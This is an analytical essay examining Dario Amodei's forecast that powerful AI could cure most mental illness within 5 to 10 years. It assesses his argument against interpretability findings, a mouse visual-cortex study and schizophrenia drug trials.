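# Dario Amodei's forecast for neuroscience and mental health in "Machines of Loving Grace"

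## What the essay predicts about the mind, and why

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) forecasts that science could cure or prevent most mental illness within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of very capable AI, and that ordinary mental life could also become a good deal better. The essay, published in October 2024, describes what the world might look like if such AI arrives and things go well. It also covers physical health, poverty, government and work. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He previously worked in biology and neuroscience, where he built probes for studying small groups of neurons.

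Amodei writes that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of addiction, depression, schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and similar conditions. Billions more have everyday troubles that he considers milder versions of the same disorders. He says he is "not an expert in psychiatric disease", as his research was on instruments. He also describes the whole essay as a set of guesses and would like specialists to write a better one.

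### What counts as powerful AI

The 5 to 10 years start only once there is what Amodei calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology and mathematics. It can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

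He does not expect such a system to remake the world in days. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or capital. For example, extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei similarly asks about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task speeds up when more or better thinking goes into it and other limits stay the same.

Those other limits are considerable. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. An experiment on cells can take days or weeks, one on animals months, and one on humans years or even decades. Experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data may be missing, or too noisy to isolate the effect that matters. Some systems are too complex for any intelligence to predict well. People also impose constraints, such as legal requirements for clinical trials and habits that patients will not change, and the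 laws of physics cannot be broken. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for instance through laboratory models that replace some work on live animals, but he does not expect the limits to disappear.

### The argument, step by step

Put as premises, the case for the forecast runs like this:

1. A small number of discoveries drives progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living systems or for intervening in them precisely, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. About one major discovery of this kind arrives each year, and together they account for more than half of all progress.
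2. Powerful AI could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. That would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".
3. Neuroscience is a branch of biology and advances in the same way, so the same acceleration applies to it.
4. Without any AI, science would be on track to cure or prevent most mental illness within the next 100 years.
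5. Therefore 5 to 10 years of AI-accelerated research might do it.

Most of the reasoning supports the tenfold speed-up. Amodei offers several signs that a shortage of talent, more than waiting time, holds back big discoveries. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many could have come years sooner. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Successful projects were often small, and nobody thought them promising at first. Many of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so different teams could pursue them at once. AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outdid decades of careful physical modelling, though at one narrow task.

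These are decent reasons to expect some acceleration, but weaker support for a factor of ten. We can measure the CRISPR delay now because someone eventually saw the use, but we can't tell from it how many similar discoveries are still unnoticed. Amodei also cites promising work, such as that on mRNA vaccines, that stalled for years because other scientists would not back it, and cleverer researchers alone would not have fixed that. He calls the tenfold figure a guess and explains that he stops there because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times, and thinking can't remove the delay in each round. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

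The arithmetic is also imprecise. If tools drive exactly half of biology's progress and only the tools arrive ten times faster, total progress rises 5.5-fold (half of ten, plus the unchanged half), and a century of work takes about 18 years. A tenfold increase requires the rest of biology to speed up too. Amodei believes it would, partly because the rest "mostly follows from" the tools and partly because AI would also plan and direct ordinary experiments. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years for biology in general, but the full 100 years in the same period for mental illness. At tenfold speed a century takes ten years, so finishing in five would require a twentyfold increase.

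The essay's main evidence that neuroscience works like the rest of biology is a short list of tools. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light, so researchers can switch them on or off. CLARITY turns brain tissue transparent, and expansion microscopy swells tissue so that ordinary microscopes can pick out finer detail. These tools fit the pattern well enough, but they are used mainly in laboratory research, because CLARITY and expansion microscopy work on preserved tissue and optogenetics requires adding a gene to the neurons. Psychiatric treatments have to work in living people. Amodei himself hopes for tools for measurement and intervention "especially in live humans", but his precedents offer the least support there.

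Biologists do not yet fully understand even organisms far simpler than humans. *Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press essay that discusses Amodei's, points out that *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes with unknown functions, and that biologists cannot predict how a given combination of mutations will affect it. The essay proposes much the same remedy as Amodei does, namely faster experiments and better measuring tools. The two essays largely agree about what slows laboratory biology, but they leave open how much longer the work takes for a human brain.

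The most important premise in the forecast for mental illness is also the least supported, namely that science without AI would deal with most mental illness within a century. Amodei says this is his guess and gives no argument for it. For physical disease he has trends to extend. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, and life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He offers no comparable trend for depression or schizophrenia. He cites growth in knowledge (nobody understood how neurons fire until the 1950s) and in the number of drugs that act on the mind, but both can grow without many people getting well. Any error in the premise changes the forecast proportionally, so if the work would take 300 years without AI, a tenfold speed-up would bring it down to 30 years rather than 10.

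### Four routes and five predictions

Amodei expects AI to speed up neuroscience in four ways, and thinks a cure would draw on some combination of them. The most familiar is through molecular biology, chemistry and genetics, where AI could help invent more drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers and speed up research into the genetic basis of mental illness.

The next category is fine-grained measurement and intervention, which means reading and changing the activity of many individual neurons or circuits. Optogenetics and neural probes already do this in live animals. Other methods, such as molecular "ticker tapes" that would record the firing of large numbers of neurons, are still proposals. Brain–machine interfaces, which translate neural impulses into signals for a computer, also belong in this category. Stanford (2026), a review of emerging technologies, links them to efforts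 to restore limb function and speech, and treats computer-assisted memory and cognition as possible in theory.

A third route, computational neuroscience, would apply lessons from AI to the brain. Some would come from interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained neural network compute and how they produce its behaviour. Others would come from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that a simple training objective, a lot of data and a lot of computation are enough to produce complex intelligent behaviour. Amodei argues that if this holds for brains, neuroscientists should focus less on the details of the computations and more on what the brain is trained to achieve and how its architecture shapes the result. He hopes this work will uncover the causes of psychosis and mood disorders, but acknowledges that he has not followed the field closely in recent years.

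The remaining route is behavioural treatment, where AI could help develop new therapies and help patients keep up with existing ones. Amodei thinks an "AI coach" that studies a person's interactions and suggests improvements is very promising.

From these routes he draws five predictions, and he hedges each differently. One is that most mental illness "can probably be cured". He expects illnesses such as PTSD, depression, schizophrenia and addiction to turn out to be some mixture of faulty biochemistry and higher-level problems in the neural network.

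Amodei thinks "structural" conditions may be "more difficult, but not impossible" to treat. His main example is psychopathy, because some evidence suggests that certain brain regions are smaller or less developed in psychopaths and probably always were. Treatment might have to return the adult brain to an earlier, more malleable state. He is "very uncertain how possible this is", but his instinct is to be optimistic.

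Amodei writes that genetic prevention of mental illness through embryo screening "seems possible". Many genes contribute to psychiatric disease, so he cautions that parents who select against it might unknowingly select against good traits associated with the same genes. He thinks recent studies suggest this is less of a concern than it once seemed, but he still expects controversy.

The essay predicts that everyday problems, such as a quick temper, poor focus, drowsiness or anxiety, "will also be solved". It also predicts that baseline human experience "can be much better", with more of life spent in moments of inspiration, love or meditative peace. Amodei calls the wider goal "cognitive and mental freedom", a counterpart to the "biological freedom" he hopes people will have over their bodies.

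Amodei's wording does not match the difficulty of each prediction very closely. He uses an unqualified "will" only for everyday problems, where it is least clear what would count as a solution, and his support is that drugs such as caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin already help a little. His summary of the section is more cautious than the list. In it, he thinks it likely that AI will bring vastly better treatments for most mental illness, "or even cure" it, so better treatments alone would fulfill that prediction.

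Amodei deliberately leaves out mind uploading, the copying of a brain's pattern and dynamics into software. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it outside the forecast's 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

### The version for investors

Amodei has restated the vision several times since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he recalled it as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed" and AI "could contribute to enormous advances" in neuroscience and other fields. In September, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*).

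Amodei worded the forecast most boldly in a video that Anthropic used to begin marketing its shares to investors on 10 November 2026. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as quoted in Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). The passage on disease drew the most attention, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

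The video's largest omission is the starting condition. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted that the period in the essay depends on when powerful AI arrives, but in the video the decade starts now. The video also omits the word "most", the separate treatment of structural conditions, and the admission that the speaker is not an expert in psychiatry. It uses a single phrase for all four diseases, while the essay set a different aim for each.

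| Disease | Aim in the 2024 essay | Reservation in the 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Eliminate most of it, with deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's | Prevent it | Existing damage may be very difficult to reverse |
| Heart disease | Improve treatment | Amodei mentions no cure |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevent most of it | Structural conditions may be harder; the forecast is a guess |

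"Relics of the past" is also a claim about the whole world. In the essay, Amodei separated developing a cure from ridding the world of a disease, and he guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The image of disease as a relic was already in the essay, where he hoped that today's children would grow up to hear of any disease as people now hear of scurvy or smallpox. In 2024 this was a hope, and in the essay's final section he wrote of the world he had described, "I don't know if this world is realistic".

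Amodei still hedges somewhat in the video. He says "I think", and in the next sentence, as Constantin quotes it, he says "if we do this right", though that condition applies to an "age of miracles" and not to the list of diseases. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible.

In the essay, Amodei explained that he seldom talked about AI's benefits because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". Two years later, he was speaking for Anthropic while it was selling stock to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). That setting also gives listeners less reason to read the missing qualifications as a considered change of mind, though it does not make the forecast false.

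The seven co-founders put the medical case more cautiously in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI will speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" old diseases. Constantin quotes their list: cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The video includes the first three but has mental illness in place of genetic and infectious diseases.

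### Whether the 5 to 10 years have begun

"Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before November 2036. If the research needs the full ten years that Amodei allowed, powerful AI has to exist already. If it needs only five, powerful AI has to exist by late 2031. In the essay, he thought such AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He described success in physical health 7 to 12 years from October 2024, between late 2031 and late 2036, as in line with "an aggressive AI timeline". The date in the video is roughly the end of that range, so the forecast has not moved forward much, but he now presents the aggressive timeline as the expected one.

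Systems of late 2026 meet parts of Amodei's definition. In September, Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers had set about 950 AI agents to search a massive DNA database, and that the agents, mostly on their own, found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Amodei described many copies working together with little supervision, though he described millions rather than hundreds, and his argument depends on more discoveries of roughly this kind. But one discovery in one field cannot show that a system surpasses Nobel laureates across most fields.

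The agents did not produce a tool either. Anthropic's experts do not know what the new enzymes do, so it is still unclear whether the enzymes are useful to biology. Biologists were in a similar position with CRISPR in the 1980s, and Amodei says it took them another 25 years to get to a gene editor. His forecast requires AI to take steps like that in two or three years.

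## A mechanism found in AI and in mouse brains

Amodei gives one concrete example of how AI research could help explain the brain. He writes that interpretability researchers discovered a computational mechanism in AI systems that was later found in the brains of mice, but he doesn't name it. The most likely candidate is a family of units in an image-recognition network, which Schubert and colleagues described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). Ding, Tran and colleagues first posted the matching study in mice in March 2023, 19 months before the essay, and later published it as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). In it, they compare their findings to high-low frequency detectors.

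The example matters to the forecast because experiments on software are much faster than experiments on animals. If discoveries about artificial networks carry over to brains, neuroscientists could skip some of the slow laboratory work that Amodei says limits progress.

### The detector in the image network

Spatial frequency describes how fine the pattern in an image is. Feathers and printed text have a high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. A high-low frequency detector is a unit that responds strongly when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side does not. For example, a hummingbird's sharp head feathers against an out-of-focus background will activate one.

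Schubert and colleagues found 15 of these units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They were cataloguing the early layers and had not expected to find anything like them. Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, noticed them first.

To check what the units respond to, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to maximize a unit's activity. The resulting images always had fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, even when the procedure also rewarded differences between images. The photographs that activated the units most also had this pattern. The researchers then tested the units with artificial patterns at various angles. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle.

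The researchers could also read the strength of every connection into the detectors. The strongest inputs fell into two groups, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture. For a detector of fine detail on the left, the fine-texture group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the coarse-texture group does the reverse. All the detectors use the same two groups in different arrangements. They send their output mainly to units that detect the edges of objects, but they also respond to changes in texture where no object ends. Three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, contain similar detectors, all about 30% of the way through their layers.

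### The experiment in mice

Ding and colleagues studied the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. They wanted to know how much an image can change while a given neuron keeps responding strongly to it. There are far too many possible images to test on a live animal, so they built a model of the neurons and experimented on it first.

On the first day, awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs for half a second each. A microscope recorded thousands of neurons, genetically modified to fluoresce when active, through an opening in the skull. Overnight, the researchers trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to any photograph. They tested the predictions on 100 photographs left out of the training. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between prediction and recording was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the best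 possible given how much a neuron's response to the same photograph varies.

The researchers then used the model to compute the image that would excite each neuron most, along with 20 varied images that should excite it nearly as much. They obtained the varied images by minimising this quantity:

L = average of max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_best, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two of the images)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, and r_best is the predicted response to the best image. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r_best. The second rewards differences between the two most similar images, and λ sets how much those differences count.

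On the second day, the researchers showed the mice the computed images and recorded the same neurons again. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85%. Many neurons had a two-part receptive field (the patch of the view that a neuron responds to). The neuron responds only to a particular pattern in a particular position in one part, and to almost any crop from a particular texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this "bipartite invariance", and they tested it by showing the mice several alternatives.

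| Images shown to the mice | Response, as a share of the response to the varied images |
|---|---|
| Best image, altered in random ways | 55% |
| Natural image patches close to the best image | 63% |
| Texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Fixed pattern in one part, texture in the other | 86% |

The altered images and the natural patches were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, so similarity alone can't explain why the varied images worked so well. The two-part description also did much better than a single texture.

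The link to the AI detectors is that in about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part favoured finer detail than the fixed part did.

### How close the match is

The resemblance is real, but looser than Amodei suggests. The AI detectors are defined by a contrast between fine and coarse detail. The mouse neurons strongly tend to show this contrast too, but they are defined by how much variation each part of the receptive field tolerates.

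The evidence that these neurons respond to object boundaries also comes from the model, not the animals. When Ding and colleagues gave the model artificial images, 99.1% of the simulated neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary. The most effective boundary was a difference in spatial frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, a difference in orientation alone for 21.6%, and a difference in both for 38.3%. There is stronger evidence for the two-part structure, because the researchers tested it in live mice and found similar results in separate electrode recordings.

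The word "mechanism" is also too strong. Schubert and colleagues traced the connections that produce the detectors, but nobody has yet shown which inputs produce the two-part response in a mouse. So far, the two systems are known to share only a pattern of response. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. In the published version, they say only that the feature may be common to both. Andreas Tolias, who led the research, still thinks the feature may be a fundamental solution to detecting boundaries, according to the trade site Eyesmart.

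The AI discovery also probably did not help anyone make the mouse discovery. Ding and colleagues were looking for any kind of tolerance to variation, and they mention high-low frequency detectors only when discussing their results. But AI did help them as a tool, because they used the model to search 41 million natural image patches for ones that would strongly excite each neuron. Showing a mouse that many images at the pace of the live experiment would take more than a year without a break. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that AI can replace some slow experiments, and arguably better evidence than the coincidence he cites.

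### Whether the details of neurons can be left out

Amodei generalizes well beyond one shared feature. He strongly suspects that most interesting questions about computation and circuits can be answered without the details of how individual neurons communicate. He acknowledges that biological neurons communicate in spikes (brief electrical pulses), that timing plays a part, and that neurotransmitters and cell physiology alter how neurons work. He compares these differences to changes in an AI model's design, and expects many interpretability findings to still hold after such changes.

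High-low frequency detectors fit that comparison, since they appear in several network designs. But those are all similar networks that learned to classify photographs, and they differ far less from each other than from a brain.

The practical case for starting with artificial networks is stronger. Researchers can record every unit, read every connection, remove any part and repeat an experiment exactly, at low cost. Ding and colleagues had to work with a block of cortex about 0.6 millimetres wide and less than a tenth as deep.

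Their study can't show whether spike timing matters. The microscope took about eight readings a second, and the researchers combined each neuron's activity over half a second, which removed any information in the precise timing before the analysis began. The study does show that a model can predict a good deal of what V1 neurons do without that information, at least for still photographs. The model also corrected for the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which partly accounted for the animal's state.

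The omitted details are likely to matter more in psychiatry, where Amodei expects faulty biochemistry to be part of the problem. Researchers might still be able to use a model without neurotransmitters to describe what goes wrong in the computation, but they could not use it to identify which receptor a drug should target.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much near-perfect access to a system helps a researcher understand it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They could observe all 3,510 of its transistors at every moment, and they treated three video games as its behaviours. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game. These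 transistors perform simple operations, such as steps in addition, that matter to one game and not to another, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they knew these transistors weren't directly connected with it.

This test favours Amodei on abstraction, because engineers explain the chip in terms of registers and adders and mostly ignore individual transistors. Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on artificial systems that people already understand, which is close to Amodei's proposal.

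But the test counts against his timetable. The methods did not recover the engineers' explanation, even with complete data and unlimited experiments. Better tools for measuring the brain might therefore produce a lot of data about mental illness without revealing its causes. Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from chips to brains, which evolved and are far more parallel, but they see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain.

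Their result about brightness is a reason for caution about the mouse study too, because a neuron can respond to boundaries without helping the animal detect them. To find out whether these neurons do help, researchers would have to silence them and see whether mice then struggle to tell objects from backgrounds. Ding and colleagues did not do this.

Schubert and colleagues had more success with their network than Jonas and Kording had with the chip, perhaps because they were explaining one kind of unit rather than a whole machine. Explaining a whole AI system has proved much harder. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of work on the inner parts of networks have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They note that Google DeepMind lowered the priority of such research in March 2025, and that Amodei wrote the following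 month about achieving an "MRI for AI" in the next 5 to 10 years. On that estimate, the method would mature for artificial networks between 2030 and 2035. Unless powerful AI speeds this up, that would leave little of the decade in his investor video for adapting the method to patients' brains.

### What the scaling hypothesis would change

Amodei also draws on the scaling hypothesis from AI to advise neuroscientists to study the brain's objectives and architecture more than the computations that emerge from them. An objective is whatever training makes a network better at, such as labelling photographs correctly. A brain's objective might be predicting what the senses will pick up next, or obtaining rewards. He wants neuroscientists to combine this idea with what is particular to the human brain, including its evolutionary history and physical limits.

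Amodei's example fits this advice poorly, because a high-low frequency detector is a detail of an emergent computation. Schubert and colleagues knew the objective and architecture of the network they were studying, and the detectors still surprised them. Similar detectors appear in several networks, which suggests that the task and the data largely determine what emerges, as Amodei would expect, but researchers found the detectors by looking inside the networks.

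Amodei doubts that the average neuroscientist shares his view of the scaling hypothesis, and says even AI researchers do not fully accept it. Some researchers who work across the two fields accept part of it. For example, Ganguli (2026) agrees in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that the abilities of modern AI emerged in an "incredibly nonintuitive and implicit manner" from scaling up large networks fitted to large amounts of data. One can accept that about AI and still think neuroscientists should study the brain's computations in detail.

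Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, come closer to a direct answer. The group, which includes Tolias, asks how neuroscience could make AI safer. Like Amodei, they are interested in objectives, and one of their proposals is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that learning reduces. But they warn against relying on a single level of explanation. They want to study the problem the brain is solving, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry it out, because studying only the more abstract levels "may miss crucial details". They don't think detailed physical simulation is enough either, since it is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently.

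Their warning is about making AI robust, but it applies at least as well to mental illness, where the fault could lie at any of these levels. Objectives and broad architecture are also presumably much the same in most people, yet only some develop schizophrenia or depression. Studying these shared features might explain why people are vulnerable to such illnesses, but to explain why one person falls ill and another does not, researchers would need to study differences such as genes, experience and the state of particular circuits.

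### How far the brain models have got

Mineault and colleagues also proposed bringing interpretability methods back into neuroscience, so that each field could improve the other's tools. The mouse study is one example. Ding and colleagues probed an artificial network much as Schubert and colleagues had, then checked the results in mice.

Ding and colleagues also studied how neurons connect, using a larger predictive model of a mouse from the MICrONS project, which recorded more than 75,000 neurons and then mapped their connections with an electron microscope. They first checked the approach on three other mice. The varied images produced 80% of the best response, again close to the predicted 85%. They then examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in the MICrONS data. The receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation than the sending neuron. On a scale where a classic simple cell scores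 0 and a classic complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting.

Neuroscientists have suspected since the 1960s that the visual system builds up tolerance in this way, but they have rarely been able to measure both the activity and the wiring of the same cells. The new evidence is still limited, because the difference between 0.16 and 0.14 barely reaches statistical significance and all the pairs involve only 19 sending neurons.

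None of this research has studied a psychiatric disorder, and the medical benefit that Eyesmart mentions is a better understanding of vision disorders. Ding and colleagues' method would also be hard to transfer to psychiatry. It works because researchers can show an exact image and measure the response within half a second, and no comparable stimulus exists for a depression that lasts for months. The recordings also required genetically modified animals with part of the skull removed, so researchers could not simply repeat them in patients. A more realistic next step might be to build models of mice with and without a gene variant linked to schizophrenia and look for differences between them. Any difference would be a clue to the illness in mice, but a treatment for people would still be a long way off.

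## Two schizophrenia drugs and the time a cure would take

Even when a mechanism is well understood, researchers must still show that a treatment based on it helps patients. Two recent schizophrenia drugs suggest how long that takes and how much of the time better thinking could save. Both work differently from earlier antipsychotics, nearly all of which block receptors for the neurotransmitter dopamine. Researchers took many years to reach the fairly simple idea behind xanomeline-trospium, which then succeeded. Ulotaront, which they found with the help of machine learning, failed in late-stage trials.

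### Xanomeline-trospium

Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk developed xanomeline in the early 1990s to treat Alzheimer's disease. It activates muscarinic receptors, which normally respond to the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. In a six-month trial with 343 patients, reported in 1997, it reduced hallucinations, delusions and agitation. But the gut has muscarinic receptors too, and about half the patients on the highest dose dropped out because of side effects. A trial in 20 people with schizophrenia gave encouraging results in 2008, but Lilly did not develop the drug further.

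The start-up Karuna Therapeutics licensed xanomeline in 2012. It added trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks muscarinic receptors but barely enters the brain. Trospium cancels much of xanomeline's effect on the gut while preserving xanomeline's effect on the brain.

In the key trial, EMERGENT-2, Karuna randomly assigned 252 adults in hospital with worsening psychosis to the combination or a placebo for five weeks. Neither patients nor staff knew who was taking which. Clinicians rated 30 symptoms on a standard scale that runs from 30 to 210 points. Scores fell by 21.2 points with the combination and 11.6 with the placebo. The effect size (d), which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores, was about 0.6. That is a good result for psychiatry, but patients started at about 98 points, so the average treated patient was still moderately ill at the end.

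The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the combination in September 2024, about two weeks before Amodei published his essay. A later trial, in patients who added the drug to an existing antipsychotic, was less impressive. Bristol Myers Squibb, which had bought Karuna, reported in April 2025 that these patients improved by only 2 points more than patients who added a placebo, a difference too small to rule out chance. The company is also testing the drug for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. In December 2025 it extended one of those trials after finding irregularities at some sites, and said it expected results by the end of 2026.

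Approval came 27 years after the Alzheimer's result. For the first 15 of those years, xanomeline's benefit and main drawback were public, and European doctors were already prescribing trospium. Someone could have combined the two drugs much sooner, so this delay supports Amodei's view that good ideas often go unnoticed, as with CRISPR. But the delay was also partly commercial, because a company had to be willing to pay for the trials. Karuna then needed about six years to raise money, find workable doses and start its mid-stage trial in 2018. AI might have shortened that too. Human trials and regulatory review took up most of the last six years, and a better idea in 1997 would not have removed the need for them.

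### Ulotaront

The drug company Sunovion discovered ulotaront with PsychoGenics, a firm that tests drugs by filming mice in an automated chamber. Software measures many features of each mouse's behaviour, and machine learning compares the pattern with those that known psychiatric drugs produce. The researchers wanted compounds that made mice behave as they do on antipsychotics but did not block dopamine receptors. They learned only later that ulotaront acts mainly on a different receptor, TAAR1.

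A mid-stage trial went well, with an effect size of 0.45. But in July 2023 Sunovion's parent company, Sumitomo, and its partner Otsuka announced that both late-stage trials, DIAMOND 1 and DIAMOND 2, had failed.

| Trial | Patients | Length | Improvement on the drug | Improvement on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanomeline-trospium, EMERGENT-2 | 252 | 5 weeks | 21.2 points | 11.6 points |
| Ulotaront, mid-stage | 245 | 4 weeks | 17.2 points | 9.7 points |
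| Ulotaront, DIAMOND 1 (higher dose) | 435 | 6 weeks | 19.6 points | 19.3 points |
| Ulotaront, DIAMOND 2 (higher dose) | 464 | 6 weeks | 18.1 points | 14.3 points |

Patients on ulotaront improved about as much in the late-stage trials as in the mid-stage one, but the placebo group improved twice as much in DIAMOND 1 as in the mid-stage trial. The companies blamed this high placebo response for the results and suggested that the pandemic might have contributed. The drug may also simply not work very well. Roche had already stopped developing ralmitaront, another drug that acts on TAAR1, after disappointing results. Sumitomo and Otsuka kept testing ulotaront for depression and anxiety, but it isn't approved for schizophrenia.

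Machine learning sped up the search here and led to a drug with a new mechanism, but it could not show whether a mouse's behaviour predicts what happens to a person with delusions. More intelligence might still have helped with the trials, for instance in spotting clinics with unreliable ratings.

### Whether an excellent drug would take a year

Amodei anticipates the objection that trials are slow. He argues that much of the delay comes from evaluating drugs that "barely work", because small benefits require huge studies. He notes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Very effective treatments move faster, such as the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks an excellent drug might take about a year from start to finish. Testing many drugs at once, with "a few tries" at each problem, would then fit within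 his 5 to 10 years.

The statistics support part of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs about this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

A trial needs roughly 175 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.3, typical of a modest psychiatric drug, and 25 per group to detect d = 0.8. Karuna took about 16 months to recruit the 252 patients for EMERGENT-2, although treatment lasted only five weeks. At that pace, recruiting two groups would take about 22 months for the weaker drug (350 people) and about three months for the stronger one (50 people). Recruitment is therefore a large part of the delay, and a much better drug would reduce it.

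But ulotaront's trial did not fail for lack of participants. DIAMOND 1 had about 145 people per group, and about 80 would have been enough to detect a true effect size of 0.45.

Safety testing does not shrink in the same way. If 25 people take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 12% (by the usual approximation, 3 divided by the number of people). Ruling out a rate above 0.2% takes about 1,500 people, however well the drug works. International guidelines for drugs meant for long-term use recommend testing roughly that many people in total, including at least 100 who have taken the drug for a year. Regulators can relax this when the benefit is dramatic, but then doctors learn about the slower harms after approval.

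The vaccines were also easier to test than a cure for schizophrenia would be. A COVID infection happens on a particular day and a laboratory test can confirm it, so researchers could count enough cases within months. They could not confirm that a person with schizophrenia will stay well in so short a time. Amodei's estimate of a year is plausible for approving a very effective treatment for acute symptoms, but much less plausible for proving a cure.

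### What would count as a cure

For some diseases, doctors can test whether a treatment has cured the patient. They consider hepatitis C cured if they can't find the virus in the patient's blood 12 weeks after treatment ends. Schizophrenia and depression have no such test. Doctors diagnose both from what patients report, how they behave and how long the symptoms have lasted, so a person without symptoms might be cured, between episodes, or well only while treatment continues.

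A widely used definition of remission in schizophrenia requires eight core symptoms to stay mild or absent for six months, so a five-week trial cannot show remission. Showing a cure would take longer, because patients would have to stop treatment and stay well, probably for years. Even if nobody relapsed in the first year, the treatment might only have postponed relapse. Testing a cure for depression poses a further problem, because many episodes end without treatment.

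The diagnosis may also cover several different illnesses. In *From Monoamines to Systems Psychiatry*, Tanaka (2025) argues that researchers long treated major depression as a single disorder and judged drugs by short-term changes on symptom scales. Brain imaging, sleep studies and measures of inflammation now point to different patterns in different patients, but few trials take this into account. If that is right, a drug could cure one kind of depression and researchers might miss it, because the average symptom score for everyone with the diagnosis would barely change.

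Amodei recognizes the measurement problem in research on ageing. He writes that the field's most important need may be reliable biomarkers, because they would let scientists test treatments without waiting decades. He adds in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing it yet. He doesn't make either point about mental illness, though both apply to it.

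A good biomarker would strengthen his forecast considerably, because researchers could quickly see whether the underlying illness had gone. However, in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?*, published on a website critical of psychiatry, Sears (2026) reports on an editorial about the next edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. The editorial argues that more biological markers will not solve the manual's deeper problems, and that diagnosis should start from personal experience, relationships and social context. On that view, a normal test result would not be enough to establish whether someone had recovered.

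### What better tools have delivered

The last decade of neuroscience is a fair test of Amodei's premise that new tools drive progress, because governments and private institutes spent heavily on such tools. In August 2026, Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist who led *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, published *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, which compares what happened with the predictions in a 2014 collection of essays (Mineault, 2026).

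Projects to build research tools did well. The Allen Institute in Seattle promised detailed maps of the brain's cell types and connections, and has published the data for anyone to use. Mineault thinks projects like this succeeded partly because they had a plan, a budget and an organisation behind them. He also finds that setting a goal for a new tool was useful even when the method first proposed did not work.

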